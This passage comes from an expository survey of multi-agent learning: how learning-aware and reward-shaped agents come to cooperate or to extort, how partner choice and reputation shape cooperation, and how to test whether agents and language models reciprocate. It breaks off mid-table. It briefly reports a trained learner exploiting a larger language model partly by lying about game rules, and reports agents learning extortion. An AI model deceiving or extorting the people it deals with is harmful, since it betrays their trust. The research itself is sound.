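A LOLA agent maximises its own expected payoff, V, after its partner's predicted learning update. That update depends on the agent's policy, so the agent gains by playing in a way that teaches its partner to cooperate. Two LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. But the method needs the partner's parameters or a good model of them, and it assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner. Piche and colleagues add that the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models.

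An agent that teaches its partner to cooperate may also exploit it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that M-FOS, a later method that needs no model of the partner, learned extortion strategies that theorists had described only a decade earlier.

In a game with payoffs 2, 1, 0 and −1, a player who cooperates lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. An extortionist might cooperate after 60% of its partner's cooperative moves and never after a defection. The partner then gives up 1 with each cooperative move and gets back 1.2 on average, so a selfish learner ends up always cooperating. The learner earns 0.2 a round, and the extortionist earns 1.4.

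Suppose two such extortionists play a long game and both open with cooperation. Each returns only 60% of the other's cooperation, so cooperation dies out and each earns a total of about 2.5. If one starts returning every cooperative move, its total rises to 3 and its partner's to 6. The partner then has a reason to return more as well. Because extortion works by rewarding the other player's cooperation, each extortionist gives the other a reason to become more generous.

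In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) found this in trained agents, using the same payoffs. Their naive learners see only the current game and update their policies after each batch of games. Their learning-aware agents remember a whole series of games, during which the naive partner updates several times, and maximise their payoff over the series.

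The first experiments used exact expected payoffs. Learning-aware agents learned to extort naive learners, even when they started by always defecting. When two of the resulting extortionists then trained against each other, they became cooperative. Agents in a mixed group of naive and learning-aware players also learned to cooperate, but learning-aware agents that trained only with each other never escaped mutual defection. They could not observe how a partner's policy changed in response to theirs, so they had no evidence that reciprocating would influence what the partner learned. Learning-aware agents therefore had to train with naive learners, either beforehand or in the same group, to learn to cooperate.

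Whether two LOLA agents learn to cooperate depends on how many of their partner's learning steps they simulate. With only a few steps, the simulated partner stays close to the real one, which is also trying to shape its co-player, and the two end up cooperating. With many steps, the simulated partner becomes an ordinary learner that the agent can extort. Two LOLA agents trained this way earned little because each tried to extort the other. When Meulemans and colleagues froze one of them and trained a new naive learner against it, the learner cooperated on unfair terms.

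When the researchers used sampled games instead of exact payoffs, the results depended heavily on details of the training. A naive learner averages over a batch of parallel games. With 100 games, for example, a move in one game has only about a hundredth of the influence on the learner's update that it would have with a single game, but the update then affects all 100 later games. The researchers' method, COALA-PG, weights both effects correctly. M-FOS gives too much weight to the current game, and when the researchers trained the same network with the M-FOS rule, the whole group defected.

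In CleanUp-lite, the small two-player version of Cleanup, agents trained with COALA-PG got naive partners to clean more and zap less. The naive partners still earned more than they did with agents trained by other methods. After training in a mixed group, the learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more evenly when they played each other.

### A varied pool of partners

The naive learners in these experiments adapt by changing their network's parameters between games. An agent with a memory can also adapt during a game without changing its parameters, because its choices depend on everything that has happened so far. Researchers call this in-context learning. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) asked whether agents that learn this way could replace naive learners.

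The agents played 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Each learning agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. The fixed strategy consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Learning agents had no information identifying their partner, so they had to infer from the moves which kind they faced. Each learning agent's reward was its own material payoff.

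Weis and colleagues used two learning algorithms. A2C is a standard policy-gradient method. Predictive Policy Improvement trains a network to predict the coming moves and rewards, uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead, and makes the agent more likely to choose moves that do well in the simulations. It then retrains the network on the games the agent has played. With both algorithms, the learning agents learned to cooperate with one another across ten random seeds.

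Two changes to the training each led to mutual defection instead. The first gave the agents the fixed strategies' five probabilities and marked the other learners as learners. The second removed the fixed strategies, so that learners played only other learners. For Predictive Policy Improvement, the second change also removed the games between fixed strategies on which the network had pretrained, but A2C, which had no such pretraining, also ended in mutual defection.

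More information about the partner led to less cooperation, probably because a learner that can tell partners apart by their labels can develop one way of playing against fixed strategies and another against fellow learners. It then has no need to adapt to a fellow learner's moves, so the fellow learner gains nothing by trying to shape its behaviour. Without labels, the habit of adapting to fixed strategies carries over to games between learners.

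Weis and colleagues tested the explanation in stages:

1. They trained an agent against random fixed strategies alone. During a game, it identified its opponent's strategy and moved to the best response, much as the Bayesian Reciprocator does by explicit calculation.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The newcomer learned extortion, taking the larger share of the payoffs by exploiting the frozen agent's tendency to adapt.
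3. They trained two of these extortionists against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation within a game, and updates to their parameters then reinforced the change.

The stages worked better with Predictive Policy Improvement than with A2C. A2C's extortionist earned about 1.25 a round, more than the 1 that mutual cooperation would have given it, but its uneven play looked more like a strategy fitted to one opponent than steady extortion. In the third stage, pairs of A2C agents moved towards cooperation but then sometimes fell back into defection, depending on the seed. The evidence that mutual extortion leads to cooperation is therefore weaker for A2C, although A2C agents trained in the full mixed pool did cooperate.

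Playing against the fixed strategies mainly taught the agents to identify their opponents, and the pressure to cooperate came from the other learning agents. In a long game, always cooperating scores higher than always defecting against only about 7% of the fixed strategies, so the agents cannot have learned to cooperate from them.

### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced the idea behind LOLA to a small change in an ordinary learning rule. A player's advantage is how much better the current moves turned out for it than it would have expected in that situation. Policy-gradient methods make an action more likely if its advantage is positive. Duque and colleagues replace the agent's advantage with

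own advantage + βγ × (sum of own past advantages) × partner's advantage

The sum gives more weight to recent rounds. γ is the discount factor, and β sets the strength of the effect. Suppose βγ is 0.5 and a cooperative move had an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and 1.5 for its partner. If the earlier rounds went well and the sum is 2, the adjusted advantage is 1, and the update makes the agent more likely to choose this move. If the sum is −2, the adjusted advantage is −2, and the update makes the agent less likely to choose it.

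Duque and colleagues' learning rule treats the partner's advantage as an agent would if it felt goodwill after good rounds and hostility after bad ones. But they derived the rule for an agent that cares only about its own payoff and expects its partner to choose actions that raise the partner's payoff. They also proved that LOLA's update has a similar form under certain conditions.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the method produced a strategy close to tit-for-tat. Its best agent also did well in a seven-player version of Harvest, where five copies of it played alongside two exploiters. It scored 1.63, against 0.94 for the next-best method, on a scale where random play scores 0. But the extra term is zero at a Nash equilibrium, so it can't lead two agents out of constant mutual defection.

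Piche and colleagues used the method on a language model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In each round of one of their games, Trust-and-Split, two players receive private rock-paper-scissors hands. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages and then claim coins. Both do best over time if they report their hands honestly and let the player who values the coins more take them. The table gives average payoffs per round, where cooperators are models trained on the sum of both players' rewards and defectors are models trained only on their own.

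| Pair | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Two defectors | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator and defector | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and defector | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The trained agent lost little to defectors and got most of the benefit of cooperation with its own copy. Training required the partner's advantages as well as the agent's own, but play did not. Training was also unreliable. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, and when Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on another model, Olmo3 7B, all three runs broke down into malformed text.

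### Reciprocal reward influence

Unlike Advantage Alignment, which changes the learning rule, *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) puts the changing attitude into the reward. Its agents are called Reciprocators, but they are unrelated to the Bayesian Reciprocator.

The method starts by measuring influence. A partner's influence on the agent is the agent's expected future reward given what the partner did, minus what it would have been on average over the partner's usual choices. The agent keeps a running balance for each co-player:

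balance now = previous balance + partner's influence on agent − agent's influence on partner

It then adds a bonus to its material payoff:

bonus = previous balance × agent's influence on partner

A positive balance rewards the agent for helping its partner, and a negative one rewards it for harming its partner. Suppose two players face payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, ignore future rounds, and usually cooperate half the time. In round one, the agent cooperates and its partner defects. The agent gets 0 instead of the 1.5 it would have averaged, so the partner's influence is −1.5. The partner gets 5 instead of the 3 it would have averaged, so the agent's influence is 2. Subtracting the agent's influence from the partner's lowers the balance to −3.5.

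If the partner cooperates in round two, the agent's bonus is 5.25 for defecting and −5.25 for cooperating. If the agent defects, the balance returns to zero and it stops retaliating. This avoids the endless retaliation of tit-for-tat, at least in this simplified case.

Zhou and colleagues first tested the agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma with negative payoffs, where each player gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Two selfish learners earned −1.98 each. When a selfish learner trained with a reciprocal agent, the learner earned −1.06 and the reciprocal agent −1.03. M-FOS, which had practised on thousands of simulated learners, extorted the reciprocal agent slightly, earning −0.98 while the reciprocal agent earned −1.06. In Coins, two reciprocal agents learned to collect their own coins without any training beforehand.

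The bonus depends on surprise, as LASE's gifts do. Once a partner cooperates predictably, its influence shrinks towards zero, the bonus fades, and the agent drifts back to exploiting the partner. This unprovoked harm raises the balance, so further harm brings a negative bonus and the agent returns to cooperation. The cycle then starts again. Zhou and colleagues observed such swings in training.

The method estimates a partner's usual choices from many past episodes, so that the partner cannot quickly make bad behaviour look normal. The weight of the bonus is set by hand, and the agent must see its co-players' rewards.

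### Preference or strategy

Zhou and colleagues' agents have a changing social preference by design, because their reward includes how well the partner does. Weis, Meulemans and their colleagues rewarded agents only for their own payoff. A selfish strategy is therefore enough to explain why those agents cooperate, although the training reward alone doesn't show what an agent's network computes.

A partner that always cooperates provides a better test, because an agent with enough goodwill would cooperate with it but a selfish one has no reason to. The learning-aware agents extorted partners that were slower to adapt. Partway through training, Weis and colleagues' agents defected heavily against fixed strategies that did not punish defection. In a bargaining game without messages, Piche and colleagues' Advantage Alignment agents earned 134 a round against unconditional cooperators, who earned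 103. These results look like what Sobel calls instrumental reciprocity.

Baker's agents are harder to classify because they trained in many episodes where they gained from a partner's payoff, and were then tested in games where they did not. They may have cooperated because a selfish agent does well by reciprocating, or because they carried over habits from those training episodes. Baker noticed that they generally did better when the information about their own preferences was labelled unreliable, even though it was accurate. This suggests that uncertainty about those preferences contributed to their cooperation.

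Weis and colleagues fixed their games at 100 rounds because that is long enough for their small networks to play as if the game had no end. A selfish agent that knew the length would defect in round 100. Its partner would then have nothing to lose by defecting in round 99, and so on back to the start. A larger network that kept count might identify the last round, and cooperation could then break down in this way. Baker avoided this in training by giving each game a 10% chance of ending after every round.

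### Partners from outside the pool

An agent trained with randomly sampled strategies gets very little practice with deliberate ones such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Both belong to the family that Weis and colleagues sampled, since each depends only on the previous round. But only about one random strategy in 10,000 has all four of its response probabilities within 0.1 of tit-for-tat's, and the same is true for grim trigger.

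Such gaps can greatly reduce an agent's payoff if it learns about its partner by testing it. Against grim trigger, an agent that cooperates for all 100 rounds earns 100. An agent that defects in the first round to see how its partner responds earns 2 in that round and at most 0 in each later round. Weis and colleagues checked their agents' adaptation on strategies from the same family as the training pool, so their results don't show how the agents would handle partners with longer memories or other aims.

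In a small version of Coins, Duque and colleagues paired their trained agents with agents trained by several other methods, without further learning. Their agents cooperated with unconditional cooperators and resisted constant defectors. Piche and colleagues froze their trained language models and had a new learner try to exploit them in Trust-and-Split, but it learned to cooperate. The same kind of learner did exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with little reasoning, partly by lying about which hand beat which. The new learner's cooperation with the trained models is stronger evidence that they resist exploitation than a match against a constant defector would be, because the learner was free to search for a weakness. But in their main comparisons, Piche and colleagues paired each trained model only with models from the run with the same seed, so those comparisons don't show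 whether agents from separate runs would cooperate with each other.

Extortion may fail with people, who are also outside the training pool. In the earlier example, the extortionist gets 1.4 and its partner gets 0.2. A selfish partner accepts this because mutual defection yields 0. With Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion, the partner's utility is 0.2 − 1.2α, so anyone whose envy α is above 1/6 would rather defect. An agent that had learned to extort selfish learners would then get nothing from a partner who would have cooperated on equal terms.

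## Choosing and leaving partners

If the extortionist's partner in the earlier example could leave and find someone who cooperates on equal terms, the partner would earn 1 a round instead of 0.2, and the extortionist would have to offer much better terms to keep it. Most of the agents described so far had to play with whoever they were given. An agent that can choose its partners needs trust to decide whom to play with as well as how to act.

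An agent can also leave a partner that defects instead of retaliating. Retaliating by defecting gives up mutual cooperation for a while and may start a cycle of retaliation, whereas an agent that leaves can begin cooperating with another partner in the next round. But a defector can also leave before its partner can respond. In *Repeated games with partner choice* (2025), Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues simulated evolution with both effects present and found that substantially more cooperation evolved when agents could leave.

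### When leaving a defector pays

The best-known rule for leaving is Out-for-Tat, under which an agent stays with a partner that cooperated and leaves one that defected. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, worked out when this rule makes selfish learners more cooperative. In their model, an agent that cooperates loses c and its partner gains b. Each agent has its own probability of cooperating, which does not depend on what its partner did, so agents do not retaliate. An agent keeps its partner if both cooperated, and otherwise draws a new one at random.

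Suppose half the population always cooperates and half always defects. An agent that cooperates in the first round keeps a cooperator half the time and draws a stranger the other half, so its next partner cooperates 75% of the time. If it defects, it always draws a stranger, who cooperates 50% of the time. The difference of 0.25 is the variance of the agents' cooperation probabilities. Over two rounds, the total gain from cooperating is

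b × variance − 2c

If every agent cooperated half the time, the variance in cooperation rates would be zero, and a partner that had just cooperated would be no better than a stranger. The variance can't exceed 1/4, so b must be more than 8c in a two-round game. Russell and colleagues give 4c, but their formula implies 8c. In longer games, b can be smaller relative to c.

Russell and colleagues proved that always staying and always leaving both end in defection. They also proved that Out-for-Tat never brings the population to full cooperation, because agents gain less from choosing between partners as those partners become more alike. Agents that also retaliate can do better than this model allows.

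### Learning whom to choose

*Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) describes an early experiment in which Q-learning agents learned both whom to play and how to play. In every round, each agent picked a co-player, which could not refuse, and the two played one Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Every agent could see the others' last moves. The agents' only reward for choosing well came from the games that followed.

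Cooperation took a long time to appear.

| Episodes | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| Up to about 2,500 | To defect on everybody, while they still chose partners badly |
| 2,500 to 5,000 | To pick partners that had just cooperated, mostly in order to exploit them |
| 5,000 to 15,000 | To defect on defectors and cooperate with cooperators |
| After 15,000 | To keep this up, so that most games ended in mutual cooperation |

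By episode 10,000, 90% of the chosen partners had cooperated in their last game. With random matching, the same agents learned to defect and kept defecting. More random exploration moved the population through the phases faster but left it less cooperative. With too little exploration, the population didn't reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes.

At first, the ability to choose partners mainly helped defectors find agents to exploit. Cooperation could survive this phase partly because cooperators played more games, and the lowest payoff was 0, so an extra game never reduced an agent's total. If being exploited had carried a negative payoff, the extra games could have lowered cooperators' totals.

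Most agents ended up with a form of tit-for-tat that copies what a partner last did to anybody. An agent that punished a defector therefore looked like a defector, and others chose it less often in the next round. While tit-for-tat was spreading, unconditional cooperators earned the most, since they benefited from the punishment without having to punish anyone themselves.

In *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Leung and Turrini (2024) gave agents less choice. The agents could only leave a partner and take a random replacement, but they still learned tit-for-tat and Out-for-Tat together. These agents, too, could see a new partner's last move.

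### Relying on one's own experience

Outside a simulation, an agent often knows only how others have treated it. *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* (Leung, Turrini and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2019 design with 30 agents that remembered only the last move each co-player had made against them. The share of games with mutual cooperation stayed below 20%. It rose to just over 40% when both the choosing agent and the chosen one could update their views of whom to pick.

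Leung and colleagues then had one randomly chosen agent watch each game and remember both players' moves. Mutual cooperation rose above 90%. With 50 agents, it fell to about 85%, but adding a second observer brought it back above 90%.

This effect is large given how little information observing adds. On average, an agent plays two games a round and watches one, so observing only doubles the number of moves it learns about, from two to four. But the extra moves come from games across the whole population. Agents chose an average of 1.5 different partners per episode without observers and 4.26 with them, so without observers, most of what they learned was about partners they already knew.

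Familiarity protects defectors because only their victims know their bad record, and a victim that knows nobody else has no better partner to go to. In the population without observers, much of the loyalty probably came from defectors returning to victims that could not refuse them. Most agents there ended up always defecting, exploitation was the most common outcome, and about nine different agents chose each unconditional cooperator in an episode.

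### Loyalty to defectors

In *To Promote Full Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, Agents Need to Unlearn Loyalty*, Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini (2024) studied 1,000 agents on a network, each with about 30 neighbours. An agent either cooperated with all its neighbours or defected on all of them, and it sometimes copied a neighbour that was earning more. It used Q-learning only to decide which ties to keep. If either agent cut a tie, one of the two was picked at random to get a random new neighbour.

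In the Prisoner's Dilemma, more than 90% of the agents learned Out-for-Tat within the first fifth of the simulation. When agents reconsidered their ties often enough relative to how often they copied each other, cooperation took over and nearly everyone kept Out-for-Tat. Otherwise, defection spread and some agents switched to staying with every neighbour, which the researchers call loyalty. Copying harmed cooperation because defectors earned the most early on, before cooperators had cut them off.

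The researchers explain loyalty with the saying "better the devil you know". If almost everyone defects, a new neighbour will probably defect too. But with their payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, leaving a defector never makes an agent worse off. A defector tied to another defector gets 0 if it stays. If it leaves, it gets 2 if it finds a cooperator and 0 otherwise. As cooperators disappear, staying and leaving become worth nearly the same, so an agent has little reason to learn to leave.

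Loyalty therefore seems to be at least partly a result of widespread defection. Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini write that neither the rule for leaving nor the level of cooperation causes the other by itself. The runs in which they imposed Out-for-Tat from the start are better evidence that loyalty is harmful. Cooperation then took over even when agents could change ties less often, and the difference grew with the number of neighbours. Very frequent changes hurt cooperation in these runs, because pairs of defectors ended up cut off from everybody else, with no cooperator to copy.

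A generous attitude can produce the same loyalty. In *Effects of parity, sympathy and reciprocity in increasing social welfare* (Sen, Crawford and colleagues, 2020), agents with fixed preferences could drop any neighbour from whom they expected a utility of 0.5 or less. A sympathetic agent gave equal weight to both payoffs. When a selfish neighbour exploited it, the agent got −0.1 and the neighbour got 5.1. The agent valued this outcome at 2.5, so it stayed. Once agents could change neighbours, every type except the sympathetic agents earned noticeably more. The highest earners in the mixed population were reciprocators that started by cooperating and put a negative weight on a defector's payoff.

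A designer who wants a generous agent could use the agent's attitude to guide how it plays and its material payoff to decide whether it stays with a partner. Raising the threshold for staying, for example to 3.5, would also work here, because a sympathetic agent would then leave its exploiters and keep the cooperators, which it values at 5.

### Reputation and group labels

Reputation lets an agent decide whom to trust based on other agents' experience. The Bayesian Reciprocator learns reputations by watching strangers and inferring their types. A simpler system gives every agent a public label, good or bad, and updates it using a social norm, a rule for judging each action. The table shows how four common norms judge an agent for helping or refusing to help another.

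| Norm | Helps a good agent | Refuses a good agent | Helps a bad agent | Refuses a bad agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Anastassacos and colleagues' agents saw only each other's last moves, so they were in effect using image scoring, and agents that punished a defector lost partners as a result. The norms called simple standing and stern judging remove this penalty by counting a refusal to help a bad agent as good.

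Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, studied what happens when agents can also see group labels. They trained 45 Q-learners in a majority group and 5 in a minority group. The groups differed only in size. In each game, a donor could give up 1 unit of payoff to give a recipient 10. The donor could see the recipient's reputation and whether they belonged to the same group. Smit and Santos measured fairness by dividing the worse-off group's average payoff by the better-off group's. Groups that do equally badly also score well on this measure, so it means little without the level of cooperation.

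Stern judging led the learning agents to high levels of cooperation and fairness. Several other norms that could sustain fair cooperation in theory did so less reliably when agents had to learn it. When the benefit of helping was smaller, even stern judging needed some agents to start out cooperative.

The outcome also depended on whether the norm treated the groups alike. In *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity* (2024), Smit and Santos used stern judging within groups and image scoring between them. Some populations learned fair cooperation, but often only the majority benefited. In their theoretical analysis, they found norms under which the majority cooperates only with its own members, the minority always defects, and neither group gains by changing its behaviour.

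The smaller group has little power to change such an arrangement. With these group sizes, a minority agent meets majority agents in about 92% of its games. Smit and Santos found that if the majority always defects, the minority can't sustain cooperation even among its own members, while a defecting minority doesn't prevent the majority from sustaining cooperation among its own.

Agents can therefore learn to discriminate by a label that is unrelated to how anyone behaves. Hiding the label stops them from acting on it directly. But if the norm still sets different standards for actions towards outsiders, the groups can end up with different reputations, and agents that look only at reputation will treat them unequally.

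### Newcomers, fees and discarded identities

Records and reputations don't help an agent judge a partner nobody knows, and an agent that can change its name can always become unknown again. In *Defection at First Sight*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) tested the extreme case, in which every new partner is anonymous. Twenty Q-learners played 20 rounds per episode with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After each round, either partner could end the pairing, which returned both to a pool for random rematching. An agent could follow one rule in its first round with a partner and another in all later rounds.

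The agents quickly learned to defect on strangers. Early in training, many also left any partner that had cooperated, so that they could exploit it once and escape retaliation. Over millions of episodes, most learned to stay after the opening defection, then cooperate, and leave partners that didn't. Cooperation settled at about 75%. Russell and colleagues call the opening defection a hazing period, which discourages agents from leaving because they would have to go through it again with a new partner.

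The table shows how much hazing is needed at these payoffs. It compares an agent that stays and cooperates after the hazing with one that defects as soon as its partner cooperates, then leaves. Everyone else hazes for the stated number of rounds and then cooperates.

| Rounds of hazing | Stays and cooperates, 20 rounds | Exploits and leaves, 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 100 |
| 1 | 58 | 60 |
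| 2 | 56 | 44 |

One round of hazing is not quite enough, and two are more than enough. Yet when Russell and colleagues allowed separate rules for the first, second and later rounds, the agents mostly learned to haze for two rounds and cooperation fell to about 60%. They attribute the drop to the larger number of strategies, which made it harder for agents to learn which ones worked best. With one round of hazing, exploiters may have earned less than the table indicates because some partners played tit-for-tat and answered the opening defection with another. Because of this retaliation, one partner also has to forgive a defection before cooperation can start.

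A designer who controls the environment could charge a fee for new partnerships instead. At these payoffs, a fee of more than 2 makes exploiting a new cooperator every round worse than continuing to cooperate with one. Both partners have to pay it, because charging only the one who leaves would penalise victims for leaving a defector. The fee also discourages victims from looking for someone better. With a fee of 2.5 and one stranger in five willing to cooperate, finding a cooperator takes 12.5 in fees on average. A victim that stays and defects back gets 1 a round, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation, so it would need more than six rounds with a cooperator to recover the fees, and in a short game it would do better to stay with the defector.

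Recommendations can spare honest newcomers both the hazing and the fee. In Sen and colleagues' network, an agent met new neighbours through its most trusted neighbour, which reported the utility it expected from dealing with them. But a sympathetic agent would report 2.5 for a neighbour that exploits it, when a new tie needs only 0.5. Reporting the newcomer's past actions would be safer, provided the newcomer can't discard the identity attached to that record.

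## Testing whether an agent reciprocates

A tester can check whether a trained policy or a language model reciprocates by having partners treat it sometimes well and sometimes badly, and recording how it responds. The tester should control the partners' moves, because when two adaptive agents cooperate, it is hard to tell which was reciprocating.

### A set of partners

Seven partners cover most of what a user would want to know:

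- an unconditional cooperator, to see whether the agent exploits it
- a constant defector, to see how much the agent loses before it protects itself
- a reciprocator such as tit-for-tat, to see whether the two reach the best joint payoff
- a cooperator that defects once, to see whether the agent forgives
- a cooperator that turns bad late, to see how long a good record protects it
- a defector that reforms, to see whether the agent ever helps it
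- a learner trained to exploit a frozen copy of the agent, to look for weaknesses that nobody thought of

The tester records the agent's payoff and the joint payoff with each partner. Against defectors and the trained exploiter, the tester also records how far the agent's payoff falls below its guaranteed minimum. When a partner changes its behaviour, the tester mainly looks at how many rounds the agent takes to stop helping and how many it takes to start again.

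The table gives results for five simple strategies over 30 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. One partner defects only in round 10, another starts defecting after round 20, and the reformer starts cooperating after round 10. The counting rule cooperates as long as its partner has cooperated at least as often as defected.

| Strategy | Points lost to a constant defector | Rounds of defection after one defection | Rounds of help after partner turns bad | Cooperative rounds before it helps a reformer |
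|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 20 | 1 | Never helps |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 15 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Counting rule | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

No single column identifies a strategy. After one defection, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift both defect for the rest of the game. Grim trigger does so because it never forgives, and win-stay, lose-shift because defecting against a cooperator earns a high payoff. They differ in how they play against the constant defector. The results also depend on when a script switches. If the reformer had switched to cooperation one round earlier, win-stay, lose-shift would have defected against it until the end, so each script should run with several switching points.

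A trained exploiter can find weaknesses that the scripts miss. For example, it could learn to exploit the counting rule by alternating between cooperation and defection. If the exploiter finds nothing, the agent may be safe, or the exploiter may not have searched well enough.

When an agent sometimes defects at random, two successive defections are a better sign than one that it has stopped helping. An agent that defects at random in 5% of rounds has a 40% chance of defecting at least once in ten rounds, but only about a 2% chance of defecting twice in a row. In *SODE*, a set of tests for language models, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) found the first defection hard to interpret because some models switched back and forth or defected early at random.

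The agent should also withdraw help only from the offender. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares 100 rounds against one opponent with 100 rounds against changing opponents. But models facing changing opponents get no record of what each opponent did, so a difference between the two conditions could come from the missing record. A stricter test would alternate between two named partners, one cooperative and one not, and show the agent both partners' records.

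When the agent is a language model, the prompt can affect the result. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varies how many past rounds seven open models can see, and reports that longer recall erodes their cooperation. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) keeps the game fixed and varies the persona, the instructions and the format of the memory. A tester should also count unreadable replies separately, because a formatting error could otherwise look like retaliation. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 play against scripted partners, and a reply that is still unreadable after one retry counts as a defection.

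### Separating reciprocity from habit

An agent that cooperates after its partner cooperates may be reciprocating, or it may just be repeating its own last move. To separate these, the tester needs four cooperation rates, one for each outcome of the previous round. Suppose an agent cooperates 95% of the time after both cooperated (CC), 60% after it cooperated and its partner defected (CD), 40% after it defected and its partner cooperated (DC), and 10% after both defected (DD). Then

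partner effect = [(CC − CD) + (DC − DD)] / 2 = (0.35 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.325

own-move effect = [(CC − DC) + (CD − DD)] / 2 = (0.55 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.525

The partner effect comes from comparing rounds in which the agent's own last move was the same, which removes the influence of habit. This agent reciprocates, but its own last move affects its choice more than its partner's does. Tit-for-tat has a partner effect of 1 and an own-move effect of 0.

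A common shortcut is to subtract the DC rate from the CD rate, but this difference can be positive even for an agent that clearly reciprocates. Here it is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, which makes the agent look perverse because it cooperates more after being exploited than after exploiting its partner. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* that the difference always equals the own-move effect minus the partner effect, in this case 0.525 − 0.325. A positive result therefore shows only that the own-move effect is larger than the partner effect.

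Win-stay, lose-shift scores zero on both effects, because its response to the partner's move depends on its own. A third number picks this up:

matching effect = [(CC − CD) − (DC − DD)] / 2

This is 1 for win-stay, lose-shift and 0.025 for the agent in the example. A partner effect of zero therefore doesn't prove that an agent ignores its partner.

Many studies report only how often an agent cooperates after its partner cooperated and after its partner defected, without accounting for the agent's own last move. This can make an agent look reciprocal when it isn't. Suppose an agent ignores its partner, repeats its own last move 90% of the time, and plays against tit-for-tat. The partner's last move copies the agent's move from two rounds ago, so the agent cooperates 82% of the time after the partner cooperates and 18% after it defects. This gap of 64 percentage points comes entirely from the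 agent's habit of repeating itself. The four rates that account for both players' last moves would give a partner effect of zero, because the agent cooperates 90% of the time after its own cooperation and 10% after its own defection, whatever the partner did.

The own-move effect has a similar problem because it also picks up differences between games. If an agent always cooperates in half its games and always defects in the rest, its last move predicts its next one perfectly when the tester pools the games, even if the agent pays no attention to its last move. To test for habit, the tester can occasionally replace the agent's move with a random one and see whether the agent repeats that move or returns to what it was doing before.

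A partner that moves at random allows an unconfounded estimate of the partner effect, since its moves can't be a response to the agent's. However, an agent that reciprocates only to increase its own reward has no reason to respond to random moves, so it might ignore this partner and still reciprocate with one that responds to it.

### Language models playing copies of themselves

Han and colleagues applied these measures to five models, each playing ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against a copy of itself. They multiplied all payoffs by factors from 0.01 to 1,000, which leaves the incentives unchanged, and used prompts in five languages. They also told each agent it was either cooperative or selfish. The last column of the table gives each model's lowest and highest average cooperation across the payoff scales.

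| Model | Partner effect | Own-move effect | Cooperation across payoff scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 37–45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.14 | 0.28 | 44–68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.17 | 0.57 | 68–87% |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | −0.10 | 0.75 | 40–49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 27–91% |

All five models followed their own last move more than their partner's. Four of them reciprocated to some extent, while Qwen cooperated slightly less after its partner had cooperated.

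The comparison probably overstates habit, because each persona lasted the whole game. At most of the payoff scales, Qwen's cooperation rate differed by about 68 percentage points between the two personas. If Qwen cooperated 80% of the time under one persona and 12% under the other, and chose each move independently of earlier moves, the pooled games would still show an own-move effect of about 0.47. That is well over half of the effect Han and colleagues measured. The same calculation for Claude gives about 0.04, but this is roughly the gap between Claude's two effects, so the evidence that Claude relies more on its own last move than on its partner's is weak.

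Grok's cooperation rate depended greatly on the units of the payoffs, so a rate measured at one scale would be weak evidence of how much Grok cares about its partner. Ten rounds are also too few to identify a strategy. When Han and colleagues matched each game to the closest of four standard strategies, about 95% of the games they labelled tit-for-tat fitted none of the four exactly.

### Language models against scripted partners

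*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on ten cooperation games and 28 other games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models' partners included 13 scripted strategies. The prompt announced the number of rounds and used neutral letters for the moves. The table shows, for some of the models, the share of rounds in which each cooperated.

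| Model | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | In round 10, the last |
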